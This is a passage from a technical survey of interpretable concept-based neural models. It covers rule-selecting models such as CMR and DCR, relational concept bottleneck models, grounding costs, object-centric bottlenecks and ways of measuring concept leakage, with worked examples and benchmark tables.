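People can also edit the rulebook during training. Debot and colleagues gave CMR too few rules for the digit sums, so some rules covered two cases. One rule for a sum of 3 covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0 by ruling out every digit except 0, 1, 2 and 3, without checking which of those four were present. When the researchers added a rule for 1 + 2 and continued training, the selector used the new rule for 1 + 2, and the old rule narrowed to 3 + 0.

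### Checking properties before use

With a fixed rulebook, a program can prove facts about every prediction the model could make. Suppose a class $y$ has two rules, "$c_1$" and "$c_1$ and not $c_2$". The program treats the selector's choice as unknown, with $s_1$ or $s_2$ true but not both:

$$y \Leftrightarrow (s_1 \wedge c_1) \vee (s_2 \wedge c_1 \wedge \neg c_2).$$

Both rules require $c_1$, so the model can never predict $y$ without it. Debot and colleagues verified in this way that a CelebA model with 12 concepts never predicts wavy hair for a face it has classified as bald. The guarantee covers the concept activations, not the photograph, so the model could still predict wavy hair for a bald man if the encoder failed to detect baldness.

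With some rulebooks, almost nothing can be proved about the model's predictions. The rulebook for restaurant reviews contains a rule for "negative" with no conditions, which is always true, and rules that require the food to be both good and bad, which are always false for a real review. The selector can choose either kind for any review, so no check could rule out a negative prediction for a review that praises everything.

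### Rules between concepts

CMR applies rules only in the final step and predicts each concept separately from the image. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-CMR, a hierarchical version that also uses rules to predict the concepts. Every concept has its own small rulebook, and the concepts that appear in its rules are its parents.

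To keep the graph acyclic, H-CMR learns a priority number for every concept, and a concept's rules may use only concepts with a higher priority. Concepts whose rules are all empty are the sources of the graph, and the encoder predicts them from the image. For every other concept, a selector uses the parents' values and an embedding of the image to choose among the rules. The model evaluates the rules on the parents' values, rounded to 0 or 1, and continues down the graph.

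On CUB, one learned rule is "black throat if not yellow throat". If a person corrects "yellow throat", the rule may give a different value, and the selector may also switch to another rule. As in the C2BM, a correction affects only concepts further down the graph. On CIFAR-10, H-CMR learned "hooves if long neck". The rule fits horses but not swans, so the selector has to avoid it when the image shows a swan. Debot and colleagues state that the graph describes the model's reasoning and is not meant to represent causes.

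The researchers tested H-CMR on CUB, CIFAR-10, MNIST-Addition and a synthetic dataset with seven concepts, five of which were noisy XORs of others. Before any corrections, it predicted concepts about as accurately as the SCBM, the Causal CGM and a network without relations between concepts. When the researchers corrected concepts from the top of H-CMR's learned graph downwards, it improved far more than the network without relations and at least as much as the other two. This order suits H-CMR, as it did the C2BM. When concepts were corrected in random order, the SCBM did better than H-CMR on CUB.

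In another experiment, the researchers supplied some of the rules for MNIST-Addition themselves, defining 18 concepts in terms of 10 others. H-CMR then stayed accurate with far fewer concept labels, because a label for a defined concept also helped train the concepts in its definition.

### Rules that people supply

Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical reasoning, often start from a full set of such rules. In DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, a person writes addition as a logic program. The network outputs a probability for each digit in each image, and the program combines them. For a sum of 3,

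$$P(\text{sum} = 3) = \sum_{a=0}^{3} p_1(a)\, p_2(3 - a),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the digit probabilities for the two images. Nobody has to label the digits. If the network is sure that the first image shows a 1 and the correct sum is 3, training raises the probability that the second image shows a 2.

Barbiero and colleagues compared DCR with four systems that were given the rules of addition. DCR scored 97.4%, against 97.2% for DeepProbLog, 97.7% for Embed2Sym, 97.9% for DeepStochLog and 98.0% for Logic Tensor Networks. Learning the rules from data therefore lowered the score by at most 0.6 percentage points. Addition is a favourable case, because 100 short rules without exceptions cover it. Barbiero and colleagues recommend DCR when the rules are unknown, and suggest that DeepProbLog might be more stable when they are all known.

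A network can sometimes satisfy correct rules with the wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. In the lecture, Barbiero considers a car that brakes according to the rule "not $C_1$ or $C_2$". The rule is safe if $C_1$ means a green light and $C_2$ an ambulance, but it may be dangerous if training has given them other meanings. CMR and H-CMR reduce this risk by training on concept labels.

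### Is the choice of rule readable?

The main objection to DCR and CMR is that a neural network writes or selects the rule through a process people can't interpret. The rule is simple, but the network's choice of rule may have already determined the answer.

DCR's success on XOR illustrates the problem. Its XOR rules always contained both concepts, so only the signs could vary. When exactly one concept is true, the rule has to match the input, for example "$c_1$ and not $c_2$". If the role network received only each concept's own truth value, it would give every true concept a positive sign. When both were true, the rule would then be "$c_1$ and $c_2$", which wrongly predicts "yes". DCR avoided this error, so at least one concept's embedding must have carried information about the other. The network therefore combined the two concepts when it chose the signs, before DCR evaluated the rule.

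Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can produce any prediction with three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. The selector can choose the first to predict "yes" and one of the others to predict "no". They concede that the selector then becomes "a proxy for y". H-CMR needs only two rules per concept, "if $c_k$" and "if not $c_k$".

This also happens in trained models. When Debot and colleagues reduced CelebA to a single concept, CMR stayed accurate, but it had learned one rule that was always true and two that together could always give "no". They agree that these rules are not meaningful. In the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, CMR learned the same rule, "a 3 and no other known digit", for sums of 3 and 4, so the selector had to use the image to determine whether the other digit was a 0 or a 1. If the digits are equally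 common, knowing all the remaining concepts but guessing between 0 and 1 would give about 82% accuracy. CMR's accuracy was 94.7%, so its selector must have supplied much of the missing information.

Debot and colleagues argue that CMR is as interpretable as the rules it learns, which is why training favours rules that resemble real examples. The fixed rulebook also limits what the selector can do, as long as none of the rules is always true.

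*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* is also the title of a 2025 paper that defends the approach more generally, calling it "neural generation and interpretable execution". It argues that interpretability is a Markovian property. In the lecture, Barbiero explains this to mean that someone who understands how a prediction follows from its direct inputs need not understand how the network produced those inputs. Calling a plain CBM interpretable relies on the same argument, since its concept encoder is also a black box. But a person can check whether a fruit is yellow by looking at it, while there is no comparable way to check whether the selector chose the right rule. The paper also proposes that a system is interpretable if a user can reliably predict its behaviour. With the missing digits, a user who knew every concept and rule still could not predict whether CMR would output 3 or 4.

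Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, accept much of the objection. They treat DCR's written rule and CMR's selection as side-channels and measure how much the predictions depend on them. They replace each input's rule or selection with one that does not depend on the input, such as the average over the training data, and count how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low. Penalizing this dependence during training raised the scores, and the designer can adjust the penalty's strength to choose how much accuracy to give up.

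On MNIST-Addition, the concepts determine the answer, so a good set of rules should not need a side-channel. Yet DCR was accurate only when it relied entirely on its side-channel, and was very inaccurate when it did not rely on it at all. CMR also failed to take advantage of its rules, partly because it averages them instead of joining them with "or". Suppose each of the ten rules for a sum of 9 has a fixed weight of 0.1. For the digits 4 and 5, only one rule is true, so the prediction is 0.1, whereas an "or" would give 1. After Debot and Marra changed how CMR learns its rules, it was almost perfectly accurate and hardly depended on the selector.

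Better rules cannot make up for information that the concepts leave out. *CLMN* (2025), which applies role and relevance networks like DCR's to text, warns that a classifier based only on its rules would perform badly because it would not fully use the feature vectors.

*LogicCBMs* (2025) describes a model with no selector. It uses a layer of logic gates, each of which takes two concepts and learns which fuzzy operation to apply to them. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the gates' outputs. If XOR is among the available operations, a single gate can solve the XOR task with a rule that a reader can see. But 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs, so the designer has to limit which pairs get a gate, and a reader still has to interpret a weighted sum of many small rules.

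## Relations between several objects

The rule "banana if yellow and not round" is about a single fruit, so a model can evaluate it on one list of concept activations. Whether Abe is Bart's grandparent depends on three people, because someone has to be both Abe's child and Bart's parent. Relations such as "parent of", "friends" and "on top of" each hold between two objects, and a plain CBM has no way to represent them.

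A plain CBM that sees only one player's hand in a game of rock-paper-scissors can't determine whether that player wins. If the hand shows paper, the activations for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 0 whether the opponent shows rock or scissors, so the model has to make the same prediction for a won game and a lost one. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a trained model, which recognised the hand perfectly as paper but scored a win at 0.31, a tie at 0.32 and a loss at 0.36. A model that also received the opponent's hand, which showed scissors, scored a loss at 1.0.

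The relational concept bottleneck model (R-CBM) of Barbiero and colleagues applies the same small predictor to every relevant combination of objects. Feeding the concepts of all the objects into a single predictor would instead fix the number of inputs. A predictor built for three disks in a tower, which form nine ordered pairs (counting each disk with itself), could not accept a fourth disk, because four disks form sixteen pairs.

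### Predicates, atoms and templates

R-CBMs use terms from logic. A predicate is a named property or relation with one or more places for objects, such as rock(v) or parent(v, u). Filling those places with particular objects gives a ground atom, such as parent(Abe, Homer). Each ground atom has its own concept activation between 0 and 1. With four people there are 16 parent atoms, including unlikely ones such as parent(Abe, Abe).

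Each predicate $p$ has one encoder $g_p$, which reads the features of the objects in order and returns an embedding. A scoring function $s$ turns the embedding into a first activation. For an atom $A = p(e_1, \dots, e_n)$,

$$h(A) = g_p(x_{e_1}, \dots, x_{e_n}), \qquad y(A) = s\big(h(A)\big).$$

The order lets the model give parent(Abe, Homer) a high activation and parent(Homer, Abe) a low one.

The designer then writes templates, which list the atoms that may help to predict another atom:

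$$\text{grandparent}(v_1, v_2) \;\leftarrow\; \big[\,\text{parent}(v_1, u),\ \text{parent}(u, v_2)\,\big].$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two people, and $u$ is an extra variable that the model fills with every person in turn. Each way of filling in the variables is a grounding of the template. A template is looser than a rule, since it doesn't specify whether the listed atoms should be true or false, or whether they matter at all. Each template has a predictor $f$, shared by all its groundings, that learns this.

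The Graph CBM passes activations between the concepts of one image. An R-CBM passes them between atoms, which can be about different objects. In each round, every grounding $r$ that leads to atom $A$ produces a new embedding and a candidate activation from its source atoms $B$:

$$h_r(A) = q\big(h(A),\, [h(B)]_{B \in r}\big), \qquad y_r(A) = f\big(y(A),\, [h(B),\, y(B)]_{B \in r}\big),$$

where $q$ is another learned function. The model then combines the groundings:

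$$h(A) \leftarrow \sum_r h_r(A), \qquad y(A) \leftarrow \max_r\, y_r(A).$$

Further rounds allow longer chains of reasoning. Suppose the model starts with the facts that Palermo is in Sicily, Sicily is in Italy and Italy is in Europe, and has a template for inferring whether A is in C from whether A is in B and B is in C. The first round can establish that Sicily is in Europe, and the second can establish that Palermo is in Europe.

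### Is Abe Bart's grandparent?

Suppose the encoder gives parent(Abe, Homer) an activation of 0.9 and parent(Homer, Bart) an activation of 0.8, and the predictor has learned to multiply the activations of the two source atoms. The model scores each candidate for the person in the middle, such as Homer. All activations in this example are invented.

| Middle person $u$ | parent(Abe, $u$) | parent($u$, Bart) | Product |
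|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Homer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Bart | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Lisa | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The largest product is 0.72, so this is the activation of grandparent(Abe, Bart). Taking the maximum amounts to asking whether at least one suitable person exists, which is why a person can read the prediction as a logical formula:

$$\exists u:\ \text{parent}(\text{Abe}, u) \wedge \text{parent}(u, \text{Bart}) \;\rightarrow\; \text{grandparent}(\text{Abe}, \text{Bart}).$$

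The winning row also identifies the person, Homer. If "and" were computed as the minimum, the counterpart of using the maximum for "or", his score would be 0.8.

If a user confirms that Homer is Bart's parent, the product rises to 0.9. If the user rules it out, Homer's score falls to zero, Lisa's becomes the largest, and the prediction drops to 0.005. As in CREAM and the C2BM, corrections propagate only in the direction of the arrow, so confirming that Abe is Bart's grandparent would not change any of the parent activations.

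The maximum is an imperfect measure of "there exists". Two independent candidates at 0.5 each give a maximum of 0.5, although the probability that at least one is right is 0.75. A false alarm also becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. If each of 1,000 unsuitable people independently had a 0.1% chance of a mistakenly high score, the chance of at least one such score would be 63%.

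### Plain CBMs and graph neural networks as special cases

A plain CBM is an R-CBM whose predicates all have one place, such as

$$\text{tomato}(v) \leftarrow \big[\,\text{red}(v),\ \text{round}(v)\,\big].$$

There is no extra variable, so each object has only one grounding and the maximum has nothing to choose between. One round is enough.

A graph neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph uses the template $p(v) \leftarrow [q(v, u)]$, where $p$ is the class and $q$ is the relation that the graph's edges represent. It passes only embeddings between nodes and computes an activation once, at the end, so its intermediate steps contain no activations of named atoms that a person could inspect or correct.

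An R-CBM is only as readable as its predictor $f$. Barbiero and colleagues tried a weighted sum (R-CBM-Linear), a network with hidden layers (R-CBM-Deep) and a version of the Deep Concept Reasoner, which produces a logical rule for each grounding (R-DCR). In R-CBM-Deep, a user can see which grounding scored highest but not how the predictor combined its atoms.

### Seven datasets

Barbiero and colleagues created two small tasks. One used 200 pairs of photographs of hands playing rock-paper-scissors. The other used 1,000 images of disks in a Tower of Hanoi, where a disk is well placed if it is smaller than the disk below it and larger than the disk above it, where these exist. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are collections of scientific papers to be classified by topic, with citations as the relation between papers. In the two Countries tasks, the model predicts which continent a country belongs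 to from its neighbours and some known locations.

The table gives AUC for the hands and the disks (50 is chance), accuracy for the papers, and mean reciprocal rank for the countries, which is 100 if the right answer always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second. A dash means the model could not handle the dataset or took too long.

| Model | Hands | Disks | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Countries 1 | Countries 2 |
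|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, one object | 64.5 | 54.4 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 68.8 | – | – |
| Black-box, relational | 100.0 | 98.8 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 87.9 |
| Plain CBM, linear | 54.7 | 51.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Plain CBM, hidden layers | 53.0 | 54.9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| All atoms in one predictor | 50.7 | 82.9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| R-CBM-Linear | 51.0 | 100.0 | 76.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 93.8 | 92.3 |
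| R-CBM-Deep | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.4 | 66.9 | 75.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| R-DCR | 98.8 | 100.0 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 75.9 | 98.3 | 92.2 |

The plain CBMs stayed near chance on both small tasks. Hidden layers did not help, because the missing information was about other objects. The one-object black-box network's 64.5 on the hands is surprising, since a player's own hand does not predict the result of a fair game. With only 200 pairs, some hands may have won more often than others by chance.

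R-CBM-Linear fails at rock-paper-scissors even though it receives both hands. A weighted sum gives each pair of hands a score of $a_i + b_j + d$, with one weight for the player's hand, one for the opponent's and a constant. Each weight appears exactly once across the three winning pairs (paper against rock, scissors against paper, rock against scissors), once across the three ties and once across the three losses. Wins, ties and losses therefore have the same average score, whatever the weights are, and no threshold can separate them.

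The disks are easier for a weighted sum because a well-placed disk mostly has to meet several conditions at once. If each of $m$ conditions adds 1 to the score, the sum exceeds $m - 0.5$ only when all of them hold.

On the citation datasets, the R-CBMs roughly matched the relational black-box network, except for R-CBM-Linear on PubMed. But they started from document vectors that a graph neural network had already learned from the same citations. Their concept activations could reflect the cited papers before any template was applied, so the scores don't measure how well the templates alone would have done. R-DCR's gain of almost seven points on the easier Countries task is better evidence for the templates, because the encoder there was the same kind of model as the black-box baseline.

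Barbiero and colleagues also ran tests on two much larger knowledge graphs, which store facts as pairs of entities joined by a relation. On WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, R-DCR had a mean reciprocal rank of 47, compared with 49 for an uninterpretable R-CBM that predicts from embeddings alone. On FB15k-237, a graph of general facts, both scored 35.

### What the rules look like

For rock-paper-scissors, one of R-DCR's learned rules is

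$$\begin{aligned}\text{wins}(v) \leftarrow \exists u:\ & \text{paper}(v) \wedge \neg\text{rock}(v) \wedge \neg\text{scissors}(v)\\ & \wedge\, \text{rock}(u) \wedge \neg\text{paper}(u) \wedge \neg\text{scissors}(u).\end{aligned}$$

A player wins with paper if there is an opponent with rock. For the disks, one rule describes a disk $v$ with a smaller disk on top of it and a larger one beneath, which is correct for a disk in the middle of a tower. Another is hard to make sense of:

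$$\begin{aligned}\text{correct}(v) \leftarrow \exists u_1, u_2:\ & \text{top}(v, u_2) \wedge \text{top}(u_1, u_2) \wedge \text{top}(u_2, u_1)\\ & \wedge\, \text{larger}(v, u_2) \wedge \text{larger}(u_2, v).\end{aligned}$$

The rule requires $u_1$ to be on top of $u_2$ and $u_2$ to be on top of $u_1$, and it requires each of two disks to be larger than the other. No tower can satisfy it. Barbiero and colleagues list it among their examples of meaningful rules without commenting on the contradiction. If the model predicted "correct" with this rule, some of the activations for "on top of" and "larger" must have been wrong, and someone who read only the prediction would not have noticed.

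The rules for papers are readable but too strong when taken literally. Under the PubMed rules, a paper is about type 1 diabetes if it cites a paper on type 1 diabetes that is not about type 2 or experimental diabetes. A paper that cites work on both type 1 and type 2 could satisfy the rules for both topics. The prediction then depends on which rule has the higher activation, which the written rules don't show.

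### Corrections, taller towers and fewer labels

To test corrections, Barbiero and colleagues added strong noise to the inputs until the encoders got about half of the concepts wrong. Every model's AUC fell to around 50. They then corrected the concepts.

| Model | Hands, before → after | Disks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM, linear | 49.4 → 47.8 | 50.0 → 55.0 |
| Plain CBM, hidden layers | 50.8 → 47.8 | 50.4 → 60.1 |
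| R-CBM-Linear | 49.5 → 47.8 | 49.3 → 100.0 |
| R-CBM-Deep | 51.4 → 82.0 | 50.1 → 100.0 |
| R-DCR | 54.5 → 100.0 | 49.5 → 100.0 |

Correct concepts help a model little if it receives them for only one of the objects involved. R-DCR's perfect scores came from correcting both the concepts and the rules. Correcting the rules matters because R-DCR generates them from embeddings, which stay noisy after the concepts are corrected, as in a CEM. A user would have to know the right rule to make the same correction.

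An R-CBM can also handle more objects than it saw in training, because it applies the same encoders and predictors to however many groundings there are. The AUC of R-CBMs trained on towers of three disks declined gradually from about 100 to about 85 as the towers grew to seven. The model that feeds all atoms into one predictor failed with four or more disks. Part of the R-CBMs' decline may come from taking the maximum over groundings, since a template with two extra variables has 9 groundings per disk in a tower of three and 49 in a tower of seven.

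On Citeseer, the researchers reduced the number of labelled papers. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Share of the labels | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, relational | 68.3 | 66.0 | 46.5 | 7.7 |
| R-CBM-Linear | 67.2 | 66.0 | 57.1 | 16.9 |
| R-CBM-Deep | 66.9 | 64.1 | 56.6 | 12.3 |
| R-DCR | 66.9 | 66.4 | 52.3 | 16.5 |

With half the labels, the R-CBMs were six to eleven points ahead. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that the intermediate predictions keep the model from overfitting. The R-CBMs' lead with 25% of the labels means little, because guessing among six or seven topics would be right 14% to 17% of the time, so none of the models had learned anything useful. On Barbiero and colleagues' own two tasks, a variant of R-DCR trained on only five labelled examples per predicate scored 98.1 on the hands and 90.6 on the disks.

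### A billion groundings

A template for a predicate with $n$ places and $w$ extra variables has $m^{\,n+w}$ groundings when there are $m$ objects. The grandparent template has $4^3 = 64$ groundings for four people and $1000^3$, or a billion, for a thousand. The model has to evaluate its predictor on each grounding in every round. WN18RR has 40,943 entities, so one such template would have about 69 trillion groundings.

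Barbiero and colleagues avoided this on WN18RR by keeping only the groundings whose source atoms all appear as facts in the training data. Training still took more than 14 hours, while their other experiments took less than one.

*Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) studies how to choose groundings more carefully. Its method works backwards from the atom to predict, and limits both how many source atoms in a grounding may be unknown and how many reasoning steps may follow one another. For R-DCR on WN18RR, raising the limits from no unknown atoms and one step to one unknown atom and two steps increased the mean reciprocal rank from 44.2 to 45.6, but training took almost three times as long. A model without rules scored 42.7 and trained about 24 times faster than R-DCR with the lower limits. Using every grounding was infeasible even for a dataset of family relations between 104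 people.

On the Countries tasks, where the researchers could use every grounding, doing so generally worked no better than using a selection, probably because most of the extra groundings were irrelevant. But strict selection can discard the right answer. For example, if the data do not already contain the fact that Homer is Bart's parent, a model that uses only known facts cannot link Bart to Abe through Homer. Photographs come with no stored facts, so the encoder has to predict every atom, and groundings cannot be selected this way.

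### Who writes the templates

In an R-CBM, the designer does. For the Countries tasks, the template was

$$\begin{aligned}\text{locIn}(v_1, v_2) \leftarrow \big[\,&\text{locIn}(v_1, u_1),\ \text{locIn}(u_1, v_2),\\ &\text{neighOf}(v_1, u_2),\ \text{locIn}(u_2, v_2)\,\big].\end{aligned}$$

Its atoms already suggest two sensible arguments for placing a country in Europe, that its region is there or that its neighbour is, so training only had to find which atoms to use. As with a missing edge in CREAM, more data cannot make up for an atom missing from the template. If the designer reversed one of the parent atoms to parent($v_2$, $u$), the model could learn whether two people have a child together but not whether one is the other's grandparent. Barbiero and colleagues call the need for templates a limitation and suggest that future versions might generate them automatically.

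When a large collection of facts exists, a program can search it for patterns. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* obtained its rules for the larger datasets this way, ranging from 17 rules for WN18RR to 500 for FB15k-237.

The relations themselves also need definitions. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defined them with fixed formulas in agents that play Atari games. The agents take a list of objects with positions and colours, calculate relations such as distance and speed, and choose an action with a decision tree. The formula makes the meaning of "distance" clear, provided that the positions are right.

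These named relations revealed a flaw in an agent that played Pong. Its decision tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, which worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball almost exactly. When the researchers hid the opponent, both this agent and ordinary black-box agents played no better than at random. Removing the opponent from the list of objects produced an agent that could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Across nine games, removing the relations lowered the decision trees' scores in six, but clearly lowered the scores of neural network agents in only one, because a network can compute distances from the positions itself.

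A fixed formula for a relation may not suit every setting. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, point out that being "left of" a ladder is useful in the game Kangaroo only if the player is on the same platform, while in Seaquest height doesn't matter. Their agents learn each relation as a function that maps the relative position of two objects to a truth value between 0 and 1. A language model writes the agent's rules and a general first definition of each relation, and training penalises departures from that definition. Without the penalty, an agent could swap "left" and "right" and play just as well, but too strong a penalty prevents it from adapting the relation to the game. The learned relations matched or outperformed handmade ones in simplified versions of the games.

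A network can also learn relations that have no names. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026), it learns relations between pairs of objects as look-up tables, without labels for them. Nobody has to define the relations in advance, but a user who sees that one block is on top of another has no "on top of" activation to correct.

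### Finding the objects

R-CBMs receive their objects separately, for example as one photograph per hand. In an ordinary photograph, the network first has to find the objects. The model in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses an existing object detector to cut out up to a set number of objects. It scores the concepts for each cut-out and for the whole image, then combines the scores, and a linear predictor uses them to classify the image. The paper tests the model on COCOLogic, a set of photographs with ten classes, such as "Pair of Pets", that depend on combinations and numbers of objects. Accuracy was 58.8% for a plain CBM, 62.4% for the model with a general-purpose detector, and 68.8% with a detector that had the advantage of being trained on the object categories that define the classes.

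This model combines the objects before it predicts, whereas an R-CBM predicts from each grounding and then takes the maximum. The order can change the prediction. Suppose an image contains a red ball and a blue cube, and the task is to detect a red cube. Scoring "red and cube" for each object gives zero both times, so the maximum is zero. Taking the maximum of each concept first gives 1 for "red" and 1 for "cube", as if a red cube were there. Keeping a separate list of concept scores for each object avoids this error but makes the predictor's input grow with the number of objects. The paper leaves relations between objects to future work.

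In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) represent each object separately and pass the objects' concepts to a separate logical reasoner. The network learns to divide an image into objects largely without labels, and only 1% to 15% of the training images have concept labels. With labels for 15% of the training images, concept accuracy was 93.8% on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The researchers then tested five rules, such as "a blue cylinder is to the left of a red object". A reasoner that learns logical rules was right 96.9% of the time on average, compared with 68.3% for a decision tree given the same concepts.

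However, the logical reasoner did almost as well (96.8%) with a simpler network whose concepts were only 70.8% accurate. Success on these rules is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are accurate. The designer also has to set the maximum number of objects in advance.

### Relations written in words

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, dispense with templates, predicates and training. They prompt a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, to write up to five triplets such as "pancake, is located near, fork", each with an importance score. The same model then answers the question from the triplets without seeing the image. It computes a distribution over the next word $y$ for each triplet $r_k$ separately and multiplies the results:

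$$p(y) \propto \prod_k p(y \mid r_k, \text{question})^{\bar s_k},$$

where $\bar s_k$ is the triplet's importance after rescaling the scores to sum to 1. An answer has to fit all the important triplets, whereas the maximum in an R-CBM needs only one good grounding.

On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 55.0% of questions correctly when given triplets, 46.7% when given a list of isolated concepts and 60.7% when given direct access to the image. For two other models, triplets improved accuracy over isolated concepts by only about two and five percentage points. When Yamaguchi and Nishida substituted triplets from a stronger model, Qwen's accuracy rose to 59.3%. It fell to 12.4% with triplets from unrelated questions, so the answers depended on the triplets' content.

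However, the model generates the triplets after it receives the question, and they can contain the answer. For example, the pancake triplet comes from a question about which food is on the plate near the fork. The model has already identified the food before it generates the triplet, so the triplet doesn't show how the model identified it.

The formula also makes it difficult to combine facts. Each distribution depends on one triplet, so the model never processes "Abe is the parent of Homer" together with "Homer is the parent of Bart", and neither fact alone implies that Abe is Bart's grandparent. In a test on 100 questions, giving the model all the triplets together raised accuracy from 53% to 59%. Yamaguchi and Nishida still keep them separate so that the importance scores determine how much each triplet contributes to the answer.

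## Whether the prediction really rests on the named concepts

Yamaguchi and Nishida's triplets can contain the answer before the model reasons from them. A concept activation can also contain the answer, though this is harder to see. For example, the task predictor may use the exact number in "Tops: 0.9" to tell a pullover from a shirt, while a reader takes it to mean that the garment is probably a top.

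### More accurate than the true concepts allow

Leakage is easiest to detect when a model does better than its concepts should permit. Kalampalikis and colleagues define it as the surplus

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{Acc}_{\text{model}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{true}},\ 0),$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. For the garments without season concepts, this ceiling is 60%. A plain soft CBM reached 91.19%, so 31.19 percentage points came from information that the eight concepts do not contain.

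For example, suppose the encoder gives "Tops" an activation of 0.99 for T-shirts, 0.90 for pullovers and 0.81 for shirts. All three are above 0.5, so the concept counts as correctly predicted every time. Let $a_k$ be the usual activation for class $k$. A linear task predictor can give each class the score $\beta(2a_k\hat c - a_k^2)$, which is highest for the class whose $a_k$ is closest to $\hat c$. With a large enough $\beta$, it classifies all three garments correctly and with high confidence. If a person then confirms "Tops" by setting it to 1, the model classifies every pullover and shirt as a T-shirt. The plain CBM's accuracy did fall to the 60% ceiling as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected its concepts.

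To find out which relations prevent this, they removed CREAM's side-channel and switched its other parts on and off. The table gives the surplus in percentage points.

| Masks in use | Independent concepts | Mutually exclusive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts only | 30.28 | 7.60 |
| From concepts to classes only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Adding edges between concepts barely changed the surplus by itself. Adding mutual exclusion reduced it to 7.60 points, though with a standard deviation of 7.8 across runs. Using a mask to limit which concepts each class could use removed it completely. In a plain model, the score for "shirt" can depend on whether "Shoes" is at 0.01 or 0.03, a difference that no reader would notice. The mask removes that connection. "Tops" could still have encoded the distinction alone, as in the example, but it did not in these experiments.

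The masks reduced accuracy. Without its side-channel, CREAM named 57.1% of the garments correctly. But it predicted the concepts more accurately than the plain CBM, with 99.1% correct compared with 96.7%.

The surplus can miss leakage. For the birds and for the garments with season concepts, the true concepts determine the class, so the ceiling is 100% and the surplus is zero however much leaks. A model that predicts its concepts poorly can also leak and still stay below the ceiling.

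### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage one concept at a time. They use mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

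where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. The score is positive when an activation reveals more about the label than the true concept does.

Suppose two unrelated concepts are each true half the time, and a label is true if at least one of them is. The uncertainty about the label is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of the first concept removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. Now suppose the first concept's activation is 0.9 when that concept is true, 0.4 when only the second is true, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding the activation at 0.5 always gives the correct value of the first concept. But the unrounded activation also determines the label, so it removes 100% of the uncertainty and the score is 0.62.

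An interconcept score works the same way for pairs of activations. It is positive when two activations share more information with each other than the two corresponding true concepts do.

A model can have high concept and label accuracy despite leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared a soft and a logit CBM that both got about 99% of the concepts and labels right on a synthetic task. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the soft model did as well as a task predictor trained on true concepts, while the logit model did 30 percentage points worse. In another pair, both models scored 100% on concepts and labels after rounding, but one of them, trained with a very low weight on concept errors, fell 67 points short after the same replacement.

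Across models trained on CUB, the concepts-task score correlated at 0.72 with this shortfall, compared with 0.44 for an earlier leakage measure. On skin lesions, the correlation was only 0.49. The scores also require true concept labels, which many datasets lack. To test leakage measures, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead builds synthetic data whose labels depend on the concepts and on a separate leakage term, so researchers can control how much information can leak.

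Parisini and colleagues also looked for causes of leakage. Removing concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear task predictor for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9, even though the concepts were complete. Debot and Marra make the same argument about side-channels, using XOR as an example, where a linear predictor has to get the answer from somewhere other than the two concepts. A task predictor that can represent the right combination of concepts, through rules or hidden layers, removes this cause of leakage.

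Relations between concepts can increase the interconcept score. In the earlier Graph CBM example, one layer of message passing turned activations of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5 and 0.5. If two activations are always equal, each can be predicted exactly from the other, even though yellow bodies and yellow crowns are only partly related in real birds. The designer may have wanted the concepts to share evidence, but a reader can no longer treat the two numbers as separate observations.

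Concept embedding models (CEMs) leak by design. Among the CEMs that Parisini and colleagues trained, task accuracy rose with the information the concept vectors held about the label and was unrelated to concept accuracy. They also point to the original CEM experiments, in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts had almost no effect on task accuracy. Giving concept errors more weight reduced leakage in soft CBMs, but in CEMs it made each concept's vector more informative about the other concepts.

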